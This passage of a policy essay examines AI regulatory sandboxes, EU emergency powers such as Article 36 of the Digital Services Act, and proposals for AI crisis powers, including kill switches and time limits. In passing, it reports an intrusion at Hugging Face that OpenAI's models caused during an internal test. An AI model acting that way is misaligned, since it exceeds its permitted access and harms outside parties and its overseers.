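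Voluntary entry makes this worse, since the company with the most worrying product has the least reason to show it to a regulator. Critics cited in The Regulatory Review add that the British scheme does little about systemic risk. A sandbox limits the number of customers, so it can miss dangers that appear only when millions of people use a product or many firms copy it. Before 2008, for example, banks' mortgage securities did not look dangerous individually.

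Sudden gains in ability can also make a test's early results out of date before the test ends. If a company replaces the model behind a medical product after 500 reviewed cases, those cases are weaker evidence of how the new version performs. Utah's draft law would make hospitals record the version of each AI tool they run, so officials could at least see when a model had been replaced.

Sandboxes may help regulators respond to a shock even if they do not reveal it. In June 2026, American officials had to improvise both the tests and the terms for Fable 5. Staff who have supervised AI products know what records to ask for and whom to call. This benefit is plausible, but neither British study measured it.

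### Capture and cost

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it supervises. A sandbox creates some of the conditions for it, because officials choose the firms, help them succeed and look better when they do. The British results also suggest that admission has commercial value. Investors and customers may read it as official approval of the product.

Utah tries to limit this in several ways. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from suggesting that the state endorses it and from excluding liability for physical harm in its terms of service. The office publishes its agreements and sends proposals to outside clinicians. Officials told the medical board that the state has no financial interest in any company's success. That addresses corruption better than capture,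 since an agency can favour a company simply because it wants its own programme to work. The medical board's public objection is a better safeguard because its members do not run the scheme.

Some critics object to the relaxed rules themselves. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Eric Bressman, a University of Pennsylvania doctor, who described the earlier renewal pilot as "giving something that is not human a medical license". The office replies that a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription and that patients keep their right to sue. Bressman's concern is stronger in the last stage, when that doctor will not have seen most of the patients.

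Marcelin warns that, in Europe, companies may choose the country with the least demanding sandbox. Common rules would reduce that risk but could not ensure that every authority has equally capable staff.

Sandboxes are also expensive to run. Each firm in the British sandbox gets its own case officer, and the FCA admitted only 118 firms in less than three years. The World Bank has warned that paperwork and a lack of resources can outweigh the benefits. Some critics add that small firms lack the lawyers to apply and handle the reporting. The British study partly answers these critics, since it found that young and small firms gained most from entry. But it covered only firms that got in, so it missed any that were put off by the application.

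All these objections matter more when a waiver lasts longer. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A company might replace its product many times in that period. Under its three-year limit, Utah has to decide fairly soon whether to change the rule for everyone or apply it again, but a ten-year waiver would let officials put off that decision for most of a decade.

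## Emergency powers written before the emergency

A delegated act takes months, a sandbox test often lasts half a year, and a sunset clause takes effect only on its expiry date. A government that has to act within days needs a power that already exists. Lawmakers can write one in advance by specifying the condition for using it, who decides that the condition is met, which measures that person may order, when the measures end, and who reviews the decision afterwards. In June 2026 American officials had no such power for AI, so they used one from export law.

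The EU has adopted several emergency powers since 2022, three of them after shocks that had caught it unprepared.

### The crisis clause in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission's 2020 proposal dealt with crises only through voluntary protocols, which platforms and authorities would draw up together.

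Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, while negotiators were settling the Digital Services Act in trilogue. Within a week the EU used sanctions law to ban the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. Bertuzzi (2022) reported in *DSA* that on 22 March the Commission asked member governments to add a binding crisis mechanism to the act. Negotiators agreed on the whole law a month later.

Campaigners had only those few weeks to object. Access Now's *Civil Society To EU* called the clause a "last-minute scramble" that would allow far-reaching limits on free expression. According to *The DSA’s crisis approach*, an analysis by the DSA Observatory research project, 38 organisations signed a statement in April objecting that the Commission alone could declare an emergency, that the draft defined a crisis vaguely, and that the measures could last for years because they had no time limit.

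Negotiators met some of these objections. In the final text, published by the Council of the EU, Article 36 works as follows:

1. A crisis exists when "extraordinary circumstances" seriously endanger public security or public health across the EU or in a significant part of it.
2. The European Board for Digital Services, in which each country's regulator has one vote, recommends action.
3. The Commission may then order one or more of the largest services to assess whether they contribute significantly to the threat, take measures against it, and report back. It must publish the order.
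4. Each company chooses its own measures, such as changing its recommendation algorithm. If the Commission finds them ineffective or excessive, it can order the company to review them.
5. The required actions last for up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more if the Board recommends it. It must report to Parliament and the Council every year and within three months of the end of the crisis.

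The Board's role and the time limit answer two of the campaigners' objections, but the definition is still broad. The preamble, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, lists wars, "emerging conflicts", terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics as possible causes. The Commission could therefore act before anything has happened. The article also doesn't make clear whether the Commission may extend an order more than once, or issue a new one if the crisis continues.

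The company's freedom to choose its measures keeps officials from dictating which posts people see, but it also weakens the emergency power. DSA Observatory points out that a company could review its measures as ordered and then decide to keep them unchanged. The Observatory expects the Commission to press for particular measures in private, where the public could not see what officials had asked for.

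In *Online Crisis Protocols* (2022), ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, asked the Commission to clarify whether a crisis under the act would count as a "state of emergency" in human rights law. Governments may suspend some rights during a state of emergency. ISD also wanted civil society groups to have a fast way to tell platforms about posts removed by mistake, since a correction that arrives after the crisis is of little use.

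### Four years without an emergency order

The Commission does not appear to have used Article 36 by early December 2026, although it has had at least two plausible occasions. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, illegal content about the attack and the war spread across the largest platforms. The crisis clause already applied to those platforms, but an order requires a recommendation from the Board, which did not exist yet. Fewer than 10% of member states (at most two) had formally appointed the regulators who would sit on it.

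In the non-binding *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2023/2425* (2023), the European Commission instead asked governments to set up an informal network of future regulators. It acknowledged that "extraordinary circumstances are already occurring" before the act applied in full. Lawmakers had written the power 18 months earlier, but governments had not yet appointed the people needed to use it.

The second occasion came in December 2024, when Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election, partly because of intelligence findings about a Russian influence operation. The Board existed by then. *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) describes how the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok 11 days after the ruling. The Commission used its ordinary powers, which let it investigate and fine a company without first establishing that a crisis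 exists.

Officials are still working out how to handle emergencies under the Digital Services Act. *EU’s Democracy Shield Prioritizes Coordination With Tech Firms Over Enforcement* (Jahangir, November 2025) reported that the Commission planned an incident and crisis protocol to help EU and national authorities coordinate faster during election interference or disinformation campaigns. In its *Annual Work Plan*, which runs to the end of 2026, the European Board for Digital Services offers to help national regulators write their own incident protocols. In December 2026 the Commission began evaluating the whole act. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* does not list the crisis clause among the provisions under review.

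The clause will soon apply to an AI product. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists compliance with crisis decisions among the duties of the largest services. If ChatGPT gave people dangerous advice during an epidemic, the Commission could order OpenAI to deal with it within days. The clause would not have helped with the intrusion at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models caused it during an internal test. The Grok scandal involved a large platform, but sexualised images of women and children, however harmful, are hard to describe as a threat to public security or public health.

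### Two laws written after pandemic shortages

In March 2020 France and Germany restricted exports of medical masks, even to other EU countries. Carmakers soon ran short of computer chips, and car production in some member states fell by a third in 2021. The EU responded with two laws. The Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023, provides for a "crisis stage". The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has applied since 29 May 2026, more than six years after the restrictions on masks.

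| | Digital Services Act, Article 36 | Chips Act, crisis stage | Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, emergency mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Extraordinary circumstances that lead to a serious threat to public security or health | Chip shortages so serious that critical sectors cannot get or repair essential products | A sudden, exceptional event that severely disrupts free movement or supply chains within the EU |
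| Decision-maker | Commission, if the Board recommends it | Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Council, on a proposal from the Commission |
| Measures | Risk assessments, countermeasures that the company chooses, reports | Demands for information, orders that factories must serve first, joint purchasing | Requests for information and for priority on certain orders, joint purchasing, limits on national trade restrictions |
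| Duration | Up to 3 months, plus up to 3 | Up to 12 months, renewable | Up to 6 months, renewable |

Each of the three laws describes a situation in words and relies on someone to judge whether it has arrived, rather than setting a measurable trigger like the score that raises a large bank's capital surcharge. The two supply laws leave that judgement to ministers from the member governments, which makes misuse less likely but requires 27 countries to discuss the matter first.

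The Chips Act's power had its most obvious test in autumn 2025. The Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, under a 1952 emergency law it had never used. China then blocked exports of the chips Nexperia packages there. European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production, but the Council did not activate the Act's crisis stage.

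Priority orders would probably have made little difference. They bind mainly factories that have a special status under the act or agreed to accept such orders in return for public money, and they could not have moved finished chips out of China. The Dutch minister could act quickly because the 1952 law already existed, but using that law, which was meant to secure supplies, helped to cause a shortage. The government suspended its order that November.

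Lawmakers also weakened the newer internal market law, which the Commission proposed in 2022. The Commission wanted the power to make companies prioritise certain orders. Under the final law, a company may decline such a request but must honour any it accepts. The law does not cover chips, medicines or medical devices, which have their own rules. Related amendments to product laws let authorities allow some goods onto the market before conformity assessment is finished, as Article 59 did for medical devices during the pandemic.

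### Chatham House on preparing for an AI crisis

International talks on AI have produced few binding rules. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, expect that only a serious crisis may change that, and ask what governments should have ready when it comes. They compare the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and WannaCry, an attack in May 2017 that encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers within a day. They conclude that four factors decide whether a crisis leads to lasting rules:

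- **Framing.** People have to see the event as a shared threat rather than an isolated failure.
- **Authority.** Somebody whom others accept as legitimate has to be able to decide quickly. During WannaCry, Britain's new cybersecurity centre could coordinate the response because people trusted its expertise.
- **Existing pathways.** Governments need laws, forums or procedures that they can use at once. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, they negotiated through the International Atomic Energy Agency.
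- **Aligned incentives.** The main players must still want the rules once the alarm has passed. In 2008 all the major economies had failing banks at the same time.

By these standards, the financial crisis produced strong institutions, while governments mostly improvised in response to the pandemic. WannaCry changed how Britain handles cyberattacks but led to few international rules, because no international body had a mandate to act.

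Three cases are too few to establish which factors matter most, and the researchers chose them knowing how each had turned out. They also acknowledge that the success of the 2008 response is disputed and that poorer countries had little say in the new rules. But their factors help explain why the incidents of June and July 2026 did not lead to an international agreement. The Commerce Department framed the danger of Fable 5 as coming from foreigners, which gave other governments no reason to see it as a shared problem, and it acted under an American law that gave them no role.

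Chatham House recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments could adopt in a crisis. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration and air conditioning. Negotiators had a full draft years before enough governments supported it. Romano uses almost the same phrase to criticize Sarbanes-Oxley, in which Congress adopted old proposals that had little support in research. Both can be right, because a draft is useful in a crisis only if its authors wrote it for that problem and tested its assumptions beforehand.

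Chatham House also wants governments to have contingency powers that take effect automatically under conditions fixed in advance. Officials could then demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions on AI systems and contact foreign governments through agreed channels, all subject to court oversight and strict transparency. It advises developers to build in "circuit breakers", which block particular dangerous outputs, and "kill switches", which stop a system altogether. Experts from national AI safety institutes would form cross-border response teams and practise with simulated crises.

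The automatic start is the hardest of these ideas to carry out. It removes the delay that kept the Digital Services Act's clause out of use in 2023, but it needs a condition that officials can measure within hours. Chatham House suggests agreeing on "red lines", such as a level of help with designing biological weapons, without setting any numbers. Schwab, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest thresholds that single out incidents countries cannot contain alone. This is sensible, but in the first hours nobody may know how far an incident will spread.

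### Kolt on rare and extreme harms

In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, written soon after ChatGPT's release, the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that AI will produce "black swans", the term Nassim Taleb popularised for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt's reason is that AI's abilities can appear suddenly, often without their developers expecting them. Companies also have weak reasons to prevent the harm, since they are racing one another and most of the harm would fall on others. He found that the American and European proposals of the time dealt mainly with immediate harms such as bias. The AI Act's later chapter on general-purpose models closed part of that gap.

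Kolt proposes five principles. Regulators should anticipate large-scale harm, use diverse methods, choose methods they can scale up quickly, keep experimenting, and give more weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits.

Diversity matters because different checks can catch different dangerous models. Suppose a company's tests and a government's review each miss one dangerous model in five. If they miss models for unrelated reasons, only one dangerous model in 25 gets past both, compared with one in five if the government relies on the company's tests.

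Giving more weight to the worst outcomes can change a decision too. A disaster that would cost €500 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year means an average loss of €500 million a year, so a safeguard that costs €1 billion a year looks wasteful. A regulator that counts the disaster at three times its cost would buy the safeguard. But nobody can calculate the right multiple, and a terrible enough imagined disaster would justify almost any measure.

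Kolt's argument creates a difficulty for emergency powers, because lawmakers cannot describe in law an event they cannot predict. They can describe its consequences instead. The bank buffer was designed for credit booms, but central banks could release it in a pandemic because the power did not depend on the cause of the losses. A condition such as "an AI model is causing serious damage that its developer cannot stop" would cover a worse version of the intrusion at Hugging Face, as well as incidents nobody has imagined.

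### The June letter measured against the five elements

The table sets out what an AI emergency power might contain and compares it with the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026, which restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Element | What an AI power would need | The June letter |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Evidence of serious harm, under way or imminent, including from models that a company uses only internally | No published standard for when a model is too dangerous |
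| Decision-maker | A named official, acting on a written finding by technical staff | The Commerce Department, under a 2018 law on exports |
| Measures | A list that runs from preserving records to stopping a model | A licence requirement for foreign nationals, which led Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone |
| Time limit | Days or weeks, with an independent decision on any extension | None; the commerce secretary withdrew it after almost 20 days and could bring it back |
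| Later scrutiny | Published reasons, a quick appeal and a report to Congress | No public technical case, little access to the courts, and questions from five senators seven weeks later |

The letter had a clear legal basis, but it did badly on the other elements, mostly because Congress had written the law for exports.

A better power could have two levels, as the internal market law does with its milder "vigilance mode". On weak evidence, officials could order a company to keep its records and let government testers examine the model. They would need much stronger evidence to shut the model down. The first level would have let them examine OpenAI's prototype in July. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has only the second level.

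If the June order had been limited to 14 days, it would have expired on 26 June unless the department had persuaded a judge or an independent panel to extend it. Anthropic could have answered the evidence at the extension hearing, and other developers would have learned what counted as dangerous. The department withdrew its controls within a week of that date, so the limit would have required little of it beyond explaining itself. Some classified evidence would have had to stay secret, but a judge can read it in private.

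### Vague conditions, misuse and emergencies that last

A broader condition for using emergency powers covers more surprises but is easier to abuse. DSA Observatory notes that wars, pandemics and climate change now overlap, so officials could nearly always find "extraordinary circumstances" somewhere. A narrower condition reduces that risk but may exclude the event that Kolt worries about. Lawmakers can compensate for a broad condition by allowing only a few measures and setting a short time limit, since a mistaken order to preserve records does far less damage than a mistaken shutdown.

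A law that lists the permitted emergency measures can still be misused. An American law of 1977 lets the president restrict trade and financial dealings with foreign countries after declaring a national emergency. Presidents used it for decades to impose sanctions. In 2025 President Trump used it to put tariffs on imports from most of the world, although it does not mention tariffs. In February 2026, about a year after the first tariffs, the Supreme Court ruled that the law does not allow them. By then importers had paid billions of dollars, so even an independent court can rule too late to prevent most of the harm. An AI company that lost its main product for a year might not recover.

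Emergency powers can also outlast the crisis that prompted them. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and it was still in force 46 years later because each president had renewed it. Under American law, Congress can end an emergency only by passing a resolution that the president may veto, as Trump did in 2019 when both chambers voted to end his emergency at the Mexican border. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. When it ended two years later, a new law made versions of several of its powers permanent.

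An emergency power over AI could last even longer, because models will keep improving and officials can always argue that the next one is more dangerous. It could also weaken ordinary regulation. A government that can stop any model at short notice may feel less need to set safety standards, and a company may hesitate to report an incident if the report could lead to a shutdown.

The best reply to these objections is that governments without a suitable power still act in an emergency, using whatever law is available. The June letter came with so few safeguards that a purpose-built power with even modest ones would have restrained officials more. This reply holds only if lawmakers also stop officials from using the older law instead. If the Commerce Department could choose between an AI power that requires written reasons and an export law that doesn't, it might well choose the export law.

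South Africa's constitution makes a state of emergency harder to extend the longer it lasts. The emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for no more than three months at a time. A simple majority of members can approve the first extension, but every later one needs 60%. An American president, by contrast, needs only to renew the declaration each year. The danger, which Breyer also saw in sunset clauses, is that a minority could end a power that the country still needed. That danger seems acceptable for an order to stop an AI model if the legislature can use the first months to pass an ordinary law.
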